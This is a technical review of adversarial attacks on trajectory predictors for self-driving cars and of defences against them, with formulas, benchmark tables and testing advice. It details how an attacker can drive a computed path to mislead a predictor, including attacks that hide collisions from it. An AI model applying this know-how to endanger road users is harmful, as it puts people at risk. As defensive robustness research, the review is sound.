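# Certified and Adversarially Trained Defences for Trajectory Prediction in Self-Driving Vehicles

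## What does a trajectory predictor do, and what would make it robust?

Trajectory prediction estimates where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds. In a self-driving vehicle's software, it comes between perception, which detects objects in the sensor data and tracks them from frame to frame, and planning, which chooses the vehicle's own path. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), describes how the planner receives the predicted paths, rules out courses that could end in a collision, and selects a safe one.

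A wrong prediction can therefore become a wrong driving decision. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a predictor that predicts a lane change when the other car is driving straight. The self-driving vehicle brakes to let the car in, which may cause a rear-end collision on a highway. The opposite error is to predict that a pedestrian will stay on the pavement when she is about to cross. An attacker can cause either error by slightly changing the past track that the predictor receives, for instance by driving along a specially computed path.

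Researchers have developed two families of defence, adversarial training and certified robustness. Much of the work on both began with image classifiers, which give one label per image. A trajectory predictor usually gives several possible futures at once, so it is much less clear what it would mean for its output to stay correct under attack.

### The task in symbols

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, set the task out as follows. The vehicle observes $N$ road users, which the literature calls agents. The state of agent $i$ at time $t$ is its position, sometimes with its speed or heading. Its past track $X_i$ consists of its last $H$ states, at a fixed time interval and ending now, and $X$ stands for the past tracks of all $N$ agents together. Its true future $Y_i$ consists of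 the next $T$ states. The predictor is a probability distribution $P_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$ learned from recorded traffic, and it supplies $K$ possible futures:

$$\hat{Y}_i^{\,j} \sim P_\theta(\,\cdot \mid X), \qquad j = 1, \dots, K.$$

Many predictors also take a detailed map of lanes and crossings as input.

Benchmarks fix $H$ and $T$. Argoverse 2 is a dataset of 250,000 traffic scenarios with ten positions per second. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard 5 seconds of past and 6 seconds of future, so $H = 50$ and $T = 60$. Pedestrian work relies heavily on ETH/UCY, a pair of datasets of people walking in crowded public places. The usual setting there is 8 past and 12 future positions at intervals of 0.4 seconds, or 3.2 seconds of past and 4.8 seconds of future. Another pedestrian benchmark, the Stanford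 Drone Dataset, gives positions in image pixels, so an error of 6 means 6 pixels, not 6 metres.

Abdel Madjid and colleagues point out that most predictors are trained on true past positions, while the tracks in a working vehicle are often noisy or incomplete. Robustness to small input changes would therefore be useful even without attacks.

### Why there are several futures

When a car approaches a junction in a lane that allows both going straight and turning left, its past track fits both futures until the driver signals or begins to turn. A model that outputs only one path, and is trained to minimise its average distance from the true path, tends to predict something between the two that no driver would do. *Social GAN* (Gupta, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) described this tendency towards average behaviour in pedestrian models and gave it as a reason for generating several futures. A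 predictor that generates several futures is called multi-modal, and each distinct future is a mode.

Four designs are common:

- A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) learns a distribution over hidden variables that stand for things like a driver's goal or style, draws several values from it, and decodes each into a path.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns the past track plus random noise into a path, and learns by trying to fool a second network whose job is to tell generated paths from real ones.
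- A transformer with fixed modes holds a set number of learned queries, each of which gathers information from the tracks and the map and yields one path with a confidence, as *Words in Motion* (2024) describes.
- A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the past track, until a plausible path remains; different starting noise gives different paths.

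Four pedestrian predictors recur in the robustness literature. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer are CVAEs, MID is a diffusion model, and MemoNet uses a memory of past trajectories and their associated intentions.

A predictor's design affects both attacks and defences. Sampling models can return different paths for the same unaltered input, so a change in the output does not prove that an attack had any effect. Sampling can also be slow. *Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Model for Multimodal Highway Trajectory Prediction via DDIM Sampling* (2026) reports that an earlier highway model's iterative procedure made drawing several samples impractical in real time, and that a faster sampler cut the time by a factor of up to 100. A defence that runs the predictor many times per decision multiplies the computation that sampling requires.

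A different weakness of fixed modes is that training usually corrects only the mode closest to what happened, so the others can drift. In one Argoverse 2 scene, Konstantinidis and colleagues found that a transformer of this kind had a mode in which two vehicles suddenly drove backwards, but no mode for the left turn that one of them actually made.

### Measuring the error

Two distances are standard. For one agent and one predicted future $j$, the average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between predicted and true position, averaged over all future steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step:

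$$\mathrm{ADE}_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{Y}^{\,j}_t - Y_t\rVert_2, \qquad \mathrm{FDE}_j = \lVert \hat{Y}^{\,j}_T - Y_T\rVert_2.$$

When a model predicts several futures, most papers report the best-of-$k$ error, which is the smallest error among the $k$ predictions. Definitions vary slightly. *Recover to Predict* (2026) takes the minimum separately for ADE and FDE, whereas *LMR* (2023) describes a version that takes both values from the path with the smallest FDE.

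This made-up example at the junction has one position per second for three seconds. Each position is given as metres to the right, then metres forward. The car actually bears left, through (0, 6), (−3, 8) and (−6, 10).

| Predicted future | Probability | Predicted positions | Distance from truth at each step (m) | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight | 0.7 | (0, 6), (0, 12), (0, 18) | 0, 5, 10 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
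| Slows in lane | 0.2 | (0, 5), (0, 8), (0, 10) | 1, 3, 6 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Turns left | 0.1 | (0, 6), (−3, 8.5), (−6, 11) | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The best-of-3 ADE is only half a metre, but the future that the predictor rated most likely is 10 metres off after three seconds. If the self-driving vehicle is coming the other way, the car is turning across its path, and the predictor has given the vehicle's planner a probability of only one in ten for that turn.

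Two companion measures do little to reveal the problem. The miss rate counts the cases in which even the best prediction ends more than a threshold distance, commonly 2 metres, from the truth. Here the best prediction ends 1 metre away, so this case is not a miss. The Brier variant adds $(1-p)^2$ to the error, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the best prediction. With $p = 0.1$, the final error becomes 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. Because the penalty can never exceed 1, a correct path scores well even when it is assigned almost no probability.

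There is still a fair case for best-of-k, because going straight and turning left were both reasonable guesses, and a measure that penalised the predictor for listing both would push it back towards one averaged path. But a predictor can score better simply by making more guesses, so a best-of-k figure means little without its $k$. Gupta and colleagues scored one pedestrian model, trained without anything to encourage diverse predictions, on ETH and UCY over 12 future steps. Its mean ADE was 0.74 m with a single sample and 0.67 m with the best of 20. *Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2020) reports a more extreme case on nuScenes, a set of urban driving scenes, where a model with 2,206 modes always had the best score on this kind of measure.

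The consequences are more serious when there is an attacker. Suppose that on the unaltered track the predictor gave the left turn a probability of 0.7 and the straight path 0.1, and that an attack swapped the two probabilities without changing the paths. The best-of-3 error would be 0.5 m before and after, so a robustness test that reported only this error would show no damage. But the planner can't tell which path is best, because that depends on what actually happens next. Some attack studies avoid this problem by scoring the most probable path. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, for example, took the most probable output of Trajectron++ as its final answer.

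### How large a change may the attacker make?

A claim of robustness needs a limit on the attack. Researchers usually define this limit as a norm ball, the set of all tracks within a radius $r$ of the observed track under a chosen distance measure. Two measures are most common, and the same radius allows very different attacks under each.

The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number in the track. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so under a fixed L2 limit, a larger change to one number leaves less room for changes to the others. Both have been used for pedestrians: *TRAJPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses L-infinity, and *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses L2.

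A track of 8 positions has 16 coordinates. Under L-infinity with a radius of 0.1 m, an attacker may shift all 16 by 10 cm at once, which moves each position about 14 cm diagonally. Under L2 with the same radius, the attacker may shift one coordinate by 10 cm and no others, or all 16 by 2.5 cm each. An L2 ball needs a radius of $0.1 \times \sqrt{16} = 0.4$ m to contain every track in the L-infinity ball, and $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$ m for the 50 positions of an Argoverse 2 track. So a guarantee up to an L2 radius of 0.3 m on an 8-position track does not cover an attacker who can move every coordinate by 10 cm, even though 0.3 m is the larger radius.

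Attacks on vehicle trajectory predictors often limit how far each point in the past track may move. Zhang, Hu and colleagues set the default limit at 1 m because lanes in their data are about 3.7 m wide and cars about 1.7 m, so a car in the middle of its lane can shift by a metre and stay inside it. Moving every point by the full metre gives an L2 distance of 2 m in their nuScenes setting, where the past track has 4 points, and almost 3.9 m in their highway data, where it has 15.

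A ball also contains tracks that no car or person could follow, such as ones that jump sideways from one instant to the next. Realistic attacks exclude these tracks by limiting quantities such as speed and acceleration. A guarantee over the entire ball also covers the impossible tracks, which is safe but may be stricter than necessary.

### Tested, proved, approved

Testers usually examine a defence by attacking it. They run an algorithm that searches the permitted changes for one that raises the error, and report how high the error went. If the error stays low, the predictor has empirical robustness, meaning that it withstood the attacks tried. The ball contains infinitely many tracks and the search visits only a few, so a stronger search may still find one that causes a large error. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, argue from the history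 of such defences that sufficiently powerful attackers eventually defeat them.

A certificate is a mathematical statement that the output has a certain property for every track $X'$ in the ball $\lVert X' - X\rVert \le r$. The certified radius is the largest $r$ for which the proof holds. The property differs between papers. Bahari and colleagues prove that each predicted position stays inside stated bounds, while the *TrajRS* certificates concern whether the error stays below a safety threshold, which is 2 m in the main ETH/UCY experiments. If the proof uses random samples, the certificate also has a confidence level, because an unlucky draw could make it wrong.

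A valid certificate can still be of little use, because its radius may be smaller than any realistic attack, or because the predictor may be stable only by ignoring its input. Bahari and colleagues note that with unlimited smoothing noise their predictor would return the same values every time, and its guaranteed bounds would be as tight as possible. Such a predictor would be useless on the road, so any certified result has to be read alongside the predictor's error on unattacked data. A model without a certificate is not necessarily weak, since it may be robust without anyone having proved it.

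A robustness certificate covers one model, typically on one recorded scene. It does not establish whether the detector registered the pedestrian or whether the planner would brake in time. It is also separate from legal approval, which covers a vehicle or its systems. In the European Union, an authority grants type approval. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, so the shared word "certify" is easy to misread.

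### The two families of defence

In adversarial training, an attack algorithm alters the past tracks to make the current model fail, and the model learns to predict the true future from the altered tracks. This changes only the predictor's parameters, so it runs as fast as before, and its robustness is empirical. Certified defences aim to prove robustness. One approach analyses how the unchanged base model behaves inside a ball around the past track. Randomized smoothing instead builds a new predictor around the base model. It adds random noise to the past track many times, runs the base model on each noisy copy, and combines the outputs, for example by taking the mean or the median. The combined output changes only gradually as the track changes, which makes it possible to prove a bound on how far an attacker can move it. Both kinds of defence are harder to design when the model predicts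 several possible futures. For adversarial training, the designer has to choose which future's error the attack should raise. For smoothing, the designer has to find a way to combine outputs without averaging a left turn and a straight path into a path between them.

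## How can an attacker mislead a predictor, and how should a defence be tested?

Most attacks in the research literature start from a recorded traffic scene. The attacker controls one vehicle, changes its past track by a small amount $\delta$, and leaves the rest of the scene alone. The attacker then looks for the change that makes the prediction worst:

$$\max_{\delta \in C}\; E\big(P_\theta(X+\delta),\,Y\big).$$

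Here $E$ is an error such as ADE or FDE, $Y$ is the future in the recording, and $C$ is the set of permitted changes. Researchers usually search $C$ with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats two steps:

$$\hat\delta = \delta + \alpha\,\nabla_\delta E, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \text{the member of } C \text{ nearest to } \hat\delta.$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta E$ gives the direction in which small shifts of the track raise the error fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the step length. The projection then brings the track back within the limits. PGD may miss the worst change in $C$ because it can stall at a point where no small step raises the error further.

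A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, which are needed to compute the gradient. A black-box attacker can only feed tracks to the model and look at the output. Zhang and colleagues' 2022 study of vehicle predictors tried a black-box search that moves ten candidate changes around and keeps the best, and it did about as much damage as PGD. They attribute this to the small search space, since a track consists of a few positions in the plane, under tight limits. Keeping a predictor's parameters secret is therefore weak protection.

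The attacker also chooses which error to raise. An attacker shifts the predicted path sideways to fake a lane change and shortens it to fake sudden braking. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran separate attacks for ADE, FDE and the average deviation to the left, right, front and rear. They used an average deviation of 1.85 m, half a lane width, as the threshold at which the self-driving vehicle would probably change its plans.

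### Keeping the altered track drivable

To rule out sideways jumps and other impossible motion, Zhang and colleagues combined their limit of 1 m per point with limits on speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration. They kept each of these three within three standard deviations of its average in the dataset. If a change to a trajectory broke any limit, they shrank the whole change until it met them all.

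The attacks targeted three predictors on three datasets, using 100 scenes from each dataset. FQA and GRIP++ predict only a single future, while Trajectron++ can predict several. Apolloscape and nuScenes contain urban driving, and NGSIM contains highway driving. A version of Trajectron++ with map input was also tested on nuScenes, which brought the total to ten combinations of predictor and dataset. The error rose by more than 150% on average, but the increase varied widely. Average displacement error (ADE) rose by about 27% for GRIP++ on NGSIM and by more than 440% for Trajectron++ on Apolloscape. Across all the attack goals, 62.2% of attacks moved the prediction by more than the 1.85 m threshold.

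Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, objected that limits taken from dataset statistics are too loose. The highest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can reach. The dataset has only two positions per second, which is too few to estimate acceleration reliably. They reran the earlier attack on nuScenes and found that 9% to 14% of the tracks it generated broke a realistic limit on how sharply a car can turn. When they corrected the limits, the attack had almost no effect. For AgentFormer with a map, it raised ADE from 1.83 m to 1.88 m.

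That result came from a weak search, so it is not good evidence that predictors are robust to anything a real car can do. AdvDO first reconstructs a dense, smooth track through the recorded positions. It then applies PGD to the acceleration and steering curvature that produce the track, instead of to the positions. A simple, differentiable model of a car's motion turns those controls back into positions, so the gradient can pass through it. A penalty discourages shifts of more than 1 m. This search raised the same predictor's ADE to 3.39 m without violating the turning limit.

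AdvDO raised ADE by 70% to 85% for both AgentFormer and Trajectron++, each tested with and without a map. Cao and colleagues summarise the increase in general error measures as more than 50%. They also computed planning-aware errors, which give more weight to predictions that more strongly affect the planner's choice. These rose by more than 37%, so the attack also worsened predictions that matter to the planner.

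They also ran two planners on the attacked predictions in 150 simulated scenes. When each planner followed a single six-second plan, a rule-based planner collided in 26 scenes and an optimising planner in 10. When they replanned every half second, collisions fell to 12 and 7 scenes. The other vehicles replayed their recorded motion, so they could not swerve or brake to avoid a crash as real drivers might.

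Yin, Li and colleagues (2024) designed *SA-Attack* to be harder to notice. They thought AdvDO's track gradually drifts from the original and joins the recorded future unnaturally. SA-Attack uses PGD to move each point of the original track by at most 1 m to mislead the model. A simulated car then follows the altered points with smoothly changing steering, and at the end heads for the first position of the recorded future. The resulting tracks never needed more than 1.8 m/s² of acceleration, while about 10% of the Zhang attack's tracks needed more than 6 m/s². Yin and colleagues tested 100 scenes from each of two datasets.

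The table gives ADE in metres before and after each attack. All three studies set their position limit at 1 m, though AdvDO enforces it only through a penalty.

| Predictor and data | Zhang and colleagues | Cao and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA, Apolloscape | 2.37 → 5.64 | – | – |
| FQA, NGSIM | 5.44 → 7.05 | – | – |
| FQA, nuScenes | 5.28 → 7.83 | – | – |
| GRIP++, Apolloscape | 1.97 → 7.14 | – | 1.66 → 3.93 |
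| GRIP++, NGSIM | 7.29 → 9.24 | – | – |
| GRIP++, nuScenes | 5.46 → 8.32 | – | 4.34 → 7.43 |
| Trajectron++, Apolloscape | 1.31 → 7.11 | – | 1.00 → 4.28 |
| Trajectron++, NGSIM | 2.31 → 9.64 | – | – |
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 5.31 → 8.73 | 2.10 → 3.58 | 3.84 → 7.31 |
| Trajectron++ with map, nuScenes | 2.69 → 6.81 | 1.88 → 3.20 | 1.99 → 5.34 |
| AgentFormer, nuScenes | – | 2.20 → 3.81 | – |
| AgentFormer with map, nuScenes | – | 1.83 → 3.39 | – |

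The attacks cannot be ranked by comparing the columns, because the papers' set-ups clearly differ. Trajectron++ without a map, for example, has a clean ADE of 5.31 m, 2.10 m or 3.84 m on nuScenes, depending on the paper. Yin and colleagues compared their own attack directly with the Zhang attack on nuScenes, and theirs did clearly more damage to Trajectron++ and about the same to GRIP++.

### When the recorded future is out of reach

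All these errors compare the prediction with the recorded future $Y$, which continues the car's original track. After the attacker changes the past positions, a real car might no longer be able to follow $Y$.

In a hypothetical recording, the last two positions of a braking car are 2.5 m and half a second apart, which implies a speed of 5 m/s, and the car stops 2.5 m further on. An attacker who may shift each point by 1 m moves the earlier position back and the later one forward, so the gap becomes 4.5 m and the implied speed 9 m/s. Even with emergency braking at 8 m/s², a car at that speed needs 5 m to stop, and its starting point is now 1 m further on. A predictor that put the stopping point 6 m beyond the original last position would be correct about the altered car, but its measured error would be 3.5 m because the test compares the prediction with the original recording.

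*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem at a junction. An attacker who means to turn left changes the approach so much that the turn becomes physically impossible, so the predictor is correct when it no longer forecasts one. Zhang and colleagues partly guarded against this by including three recorded future points when they checked their limits, but those limits were loose. SA-Attack steers back only to the first future position.

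Schumann and colleagues alter the past and future together. Like AdvDO, they change acceleration and curvature instead of positions, by at most 2 m/s² and 0.05 per metre at each step. Each altered past position must stay within 0.9 m of the original. The altered future must stay within 0.9 m of the original path, though the car may drive it somewhat faster or slower. To enforce these limits, they add a penalty of $-\ln(0.9 - d)$ for each position, where $d$ is its distance from the original. The penalty grows to infinity as $d$ approaches 0.9 m. Any track the attack finds therefore has a drivable continuation close to what the car really did.

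They tested Trajectron++ on L-GAP, a driving-simulator dataset in which people turn left across the path of an oncoming self-driving vehicle. They used 1,024 turns, each with 1.2 seconds of past motion and 1.2 seconds of future motion, and averaged the error over 100 predicted paths. Each attack below aimed to raise ADE.

| What the attacker changes | ADE (m) | Average acceleration in the past track (m/s²) |
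|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 | 0.5 |
| Past positions | 4.045 | 53.4 |
| Past positions, with the limits of the Zhang attack | 3.073 | 49.4 |
| Past controls | 1.030 | 1.7 |
| Past and future controls | 0.250 | 0.9 |

The two largest errors come from tracks with an average acceleration of about five times gravity, which no car can produce. L-GAP is a hard test for the Zhang attack because the dataset contains collisions, so limits taken from its statistics are unusually loose. The drop from 1.030 m to 0.250 m is more informative, because a car could drive both kinds of track. About 85% of the remaining rise in error disappeared once the attack had to produce tracks from which a suitable future was still possible.

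Not all of that 85% is false harm. The final attack moved the past track by at most 0.15 m on average, well below the 0.9 m limit. When Schumann and colleagues kept the same constraints but optimised the attack to raise FDE instead of ADE, ADE reached 0.581 m, more than twice its value when the attack targeted ADE. The worst drivable attack can therefore raise ADE to at least that level, about five times the clean error. Earlier figures did overstate the harm, but this experiment does not show by how much, and it covers only one predictor and one manoeuvre.

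The same study includes an attack that ordinary error measures would miss. The attacker seeks a path that collides with the self-driving vehicle while keeping the predictions close to those for the harmless track. When the attacker altered controls, 72% of the altered paths led to a collision that the model did not predict. The self-driving vehicle would have had 1.2 seconds to react. Yet ADE was 0.123 m or less, about the same as on the clean data, because it compares the prediction with the recorded path, not the path the attacker now drives.

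### Other models and real roads

An attacker without access to the victim's predictor can prepare the attack on another model and hope that it transfers. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Apolloscape by dividing the error on the new model by the error on the model for which they had computed the attack. For tracks computed on the other two models, this ratio was 61% to 65% on FQA, 40% to 43% on GRIP++ and about 16% on Trajectron++. Even so, 90% of the transferred tracks raised the error. Cao and colleagues instead compared the increases in error, and found that at least 77% of the increase carried over between versions of the same predictor with and without a map. In their 2026 study of smoothing, Schumann and colleagues describe such attacks as remarkably transferable between models trained on similar data.

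Attackers may need even less information. *DTP-Attack* (2026) proposes a decision-based black-box attack, in which the attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded and cannot use the size of the error to guide the search.

To carry out an attack on the road, someone would have to drive the computed path. The attacker would first have to guess how the surrounding traffic will move, but Zhang and colleagues found that this matters little, because the attacking car's own track causes most of the effect. Misleading the vehicle for longer is harder, because it makes a new prediction every fraction of a second and one driven path has to mislead all of these predictions. On Apolloscape, an attack on a single prediction raised ADE by 239%, while an attack on three seconds of successive predictions raised it by 142%.

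A sustained attack can still be dangerous. In one scene, Zhang and colleagues let each point move by up to 0.5 m. GRIP++'s average leftward error grew from 0.18 m to 1.27 m, and the falsely predicted lane change would have made the self-driving vehicle brake at 12 m/s², which is harder than its software allows in normal driving. They also reproduced the attack in a simulator on Baidu Apollo 6.0, an open-source driving system.

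An attacker could also make the victim's sensors report a track that nobody drove, though the evidence for this is much thinner. Yu (2025), in *Enduring Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, notes that existing attacks typically write false positions directly into the predictor's input. This skips the detector and tracker, which could distort or remove a change of 20 cm. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a review of a wider field, lists attacks that corrupt the map given to a predictor and others that manipulate a robot's physical surroundings to make its planner fail. Neither paper shows how well a small false shift in a car's track would survive real perception software.

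### What a fair test of a defence requires

If a defence changes how the model computes its output, an attack designed for the old model may fail even though the new model is still vulnerable. Suppose a defence rounds every past position to a half-metre grid. A very small shift almost never changes the rounded position, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD makes no progress. The error stays low, which makes the defence look effective. But a larger shift can still push a position into the next grid cell, and an attacker can find such a shift by computing the gradient as if the rounding were absent.

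This is called gradient masking, and it misled researchers working on image classifiers for years. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on missing, misleading or random gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, mostly by replacing the step that blocked the gradient with a smooth approximation, or by averaging the gradient over the randomness.

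A test therefore needs an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account. Zhang and colleagues tested their track-smoothing filter this way, running the filter inside every step of the attack and taking gradients through it.

Random steps need particular care. If a defence adds noise $\varepsilon$ to the track before running the predictor $f$, the gradient from one noisy run may point in a poor direction. The attacker should average over $m$ draws:

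$$\nabla_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[E(f(X+\delta+\varepsilon),Y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_\delta\, E\big(f(X+\delta+\varepsilon_j),Y\big).$$

An attack on randomized smoothing should target the combined output rather than the individual noisy predictions, because the planner receives only the combined output. If the defence returns the mean of the noisy predictions, the attack should raise the error of that mean, $E\big(\tfrac{1}{m}\sum_j f(X+\delta+\varepsilon_j),Y\big)$. Errors in individual runs can point in opposite directions and cancel when averaged, so an attack that raises them may barely change the mean. Predictors that sample their outputs add further randomness, and the attacker should average over that too.

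Testing at one perturbation bound is not enough, because predictors fail at very different bounds. In the 2026 smoothing study, the undefended Trajectron++'s ADE on L-GAP rose from 0.473 m without an attack to 0.663 m, 0.844 m and 2.057 m at bounds of 0.25 m, 0.5 m and 1 m, with most of the increase between the last two bounds. On rounD, a dataset of German roundabout recordings, the ADE of an undefended Trajectron++ model rose from 0.116 m to 4.989 m at the smallest bound. ADAPT, another predictor, rose only from 0.537 m to 0.747 m on rounD at the largest bound. Testing at several bounds also helps to expose a broken attack. If the error stays flat as the bound grows, or a black-box search increases the error more than PGD does, the gradient is probably misleading.

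The test attacks should include tracks that a car could drive. A defence that stops only tracks with accelerations of 50 m/s² may just be filtering out impossible motion, and Schumann and colleagues note that simple filters on acceleration and steering would catch such tracks. Given the FDE result on L-GAP, tests should run attacks with several goals and report the worst outcome. A defence trained on attacked tracks should also be tested on attacks that were not used in its training.

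Finally, a test should report the clean error beside each attacked error, in metres. On Apolloscape, FQA had an attacked ADE of 5.64 m, lower than Trajectron++'s 7.11 m. Zhang and colleagues explain that FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so changes elsewhere in the track have little effect. But FQA's clean ADE was higher, at 2.37 m against 1.31 m, and a vehicle on the road will meet far more ordinary tracks than attacked ones. Percentage increases alone can also mislead. GRIP++ on highway data had one of the smallest in that study, largely because its clean error was already more than 7 m.

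## How is a multi-modal predictor trained against attacks, and what does it cost?

RobustTraj is the main attempt to apply adversarial training to predictors that output several possible futures. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tests it on vehicle data. Cao also led the work on AdvDO, but RobustTraj trains against a different attack that is less restricted than AdvDO.

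### The min-max objective

Adversarial training puts an attack inside ordinary training:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}(X+\delta,\,Y).$$

For each scene in a training batch, the inner maximisation uses PGD to search for the change $\delta$, of at most $\epsilon$ per coordinate, that maximises the current model's loss $\mathcal{L}$. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered track. For the next batch, PGD starts again against the updated model.

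The target $Y$ stays the same however the attack alters the past, even when a car with the altered past could no longer follow the recorded future, as in the braking example. Training with a large $\epsilon$ therefore teaches the predictor to give less weight to differences in speed that are informative on ordinary roads.

The loss depends on the type of predictor. For a CVAE, Cao and colleagues use

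$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p_\theta(Y\mid X,Z)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(Z\mid X,Y)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(Z\mid X)\big) + \min_k\lVert\hat Y^{(k)}-Y\rVert^2.$$

Here $Z$ is the CVAE's hidden variable, or latent. During training, a second network, $q_\phi$, takes the true future as input and infers which latents would fit it. The first term trains the model to decode those latents into the true future. The second measures the difference between the distribution of latents predicted from the past alone and the distribution inferred by $q_\phi$, and minimising it moves the predicted distribution towards the inferred one. The third is the squared error of the closest of $K$ sampled futures, and it encourages the model to make varied predictions. The true future isn't available on the road, so the predictor draws $Z$ from $p_\theta(Z\mid X)$, a normal distribution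 whose mean and spread depend on the past track.

Using this loss directly in the min-max objective works badly. With a bound of 0.5 m, it cut AgentFormer's ADE under attack by 25%, from 5.09 m to 3.81 m, but raised its ADE on ordinary traffic by 35%, from 1.86 m to 2.52 m.

### Attacking through the mean latent

Part of the trouble lies in the attack. The obvious way to attack a sampling predictor is to raise the error of its best sample:

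$$\delta = \arg\max_{\delta}\;\min_{k}\;\lVert p_\theta(Y\mid X+\delta,\,Z^{(k)})-Y\rVert^2,$$

where $p_\theta(Y\mid\cdot)$ stands for the decoded path. But every gradient step then depends on random draws. Suppose that the closest sample at one step is a left turn and at the next a straight path. The first gradient shifts the track so as to spoil the left turn and the second so as to spoil the straight path, and the two shifts may partly undo each other. This is a case of the gradient masking described above, except that here it weakens the training itself. The model practises on feeble attacks and remains vulnerable to strong ones.

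RobustTraj removes the randomness during the attack. It replaces the sampled latent by the mean of the latent distribution, which for a normal distribution is also its most likely value:

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\delta}\;\lVert p_\theta(Y\mid X+\delta,\,\hat Z)-Y\rVert^2,\qquad \hat Z=\mu_\theta(X+\delta).$$

Cao and colleagues call this the deterministic attack. The gradient reaches $\delta$ through both the decoder, which takes the altered track as input, and the mean latent, which changes with the track. Each step needs only one decoded path, so it takes much less computation than averaging the gradient over many draws.

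They compared it with two other attacks that avoid sampling. The latent attack makes the latents inferred from the altered track differ as much as possible from those inferred from the clean one. The context attack does the same for the encoder's summary of the past track. A large change in either of these internal quantities does not necessarily produce a large error in metres. The comparison used mini-AgentFormer, a version of AgentFormer with no map input and one transformer layer instead of two.

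| Attack used in training | Attacked ADE, 0.5 m bound | Attacked ADE, 1 m bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.86 | 11.53 |
| Standard adversarial training | 5.44 | 9.20 |
| Latent attack | 4.10 | 4.71 |
| Context attack | 3.94 | 4.78 |
| Deterministic attack | 3.88 | 4.35 |

The deterministic attack works best, but the other two are nearly as good, and all three are much better than the standard version. Avoiding the random draws seems to matter more than which quantity the attack raises.

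Using the mean latent to generate training attacks has a drawback for a multi-modal predictor. At a junction, the mean latent may decode into the straight path, in which case the attacks are optimised to spoil only that prediction. The outer loss still samples other latents on the altered track, so the left turn gets some training, but not on tracks altered specifically to spoil it. The published results do not separate common modes from rare ones, so it is unclear how far the protection extends to the rare ones.

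### When a model learns to ignore its input

Cao and colleagues saw a second danger in training on attacked tracks that keep changing. A predictor's encoder $f$ summarises the past track as a context $C=f(X)$, which the decoder combines with the latent $Z$. Ordinary training doesn't limit the encoder's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that caused it. A shift of 0.5 m in the track could therefore change the context by an arbitrarily large amount. If the context becomes too noisy to be informative, the model can lower its loss most easily by ignoring it. It then learns $p(Y\mid Z)$, the range of futures that are common in general, instead of $p(Y\mid X,Z)$.

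Their lemma shows that such an encoder can exist, but not that training will find one. To test whether the problem occurs in practice, they trained three CVAEs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. Each model received the top-left quarter of an image as its condition $X$ and learned to generate the other three quarters, $Y$. The first model was trained with clean top-left quarters, the second with salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) added to them, and the third with top-left quarters altered by an attack.

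The clean model generated digits that depended strongly on the quarter it received. The output of the model trained on attacked quarters mostly depended little on the quarter, and the same latent produced the same digit whichever quarter was given. Cao and colleagues generated ten completions for each of 10,000 test images, then used a separate classifier, 99% accurate on real digits, to measure the average confidence that the completions showed the original digit. This confidence fell as either adversarial or random pixel noise increased, and adversarial noise did more harm.

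In a trajectory predictor, the same failure would produce a fixed set of futures. Every car near a junction would get some straight paths, some left turns and some stops, whether or not it had already slowed down and begun to turn. An attacker could do little to such a predictor, because its output would hardly depend on the car's track. Its best-of-five error might still look acceptable, since one of several varied futures is often close to the truth. But the predictor would lose most of its value to the planner, which needs to know what each particular car is likely to do.

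Extending the explanation from digits to traffic is an inference, because the nuScenes experiments do not measure how strongly the predictions depend on a car's past track. That track also gives a predictor much more information than a quarter of a digit does. Standard adversarial training raised AgentFormer's clean error by 35%, which is consistent with the explanation, but also with the loss of accuracy that adversarial training tends to cause in image classifiers.

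### Three ways to protect clean accuracy

RobustTraj adds a penalty on the distance between the encoded clean track and the encoded attacked track,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=\lVert f(X+\delta)-f(X)\rVert_2,$$

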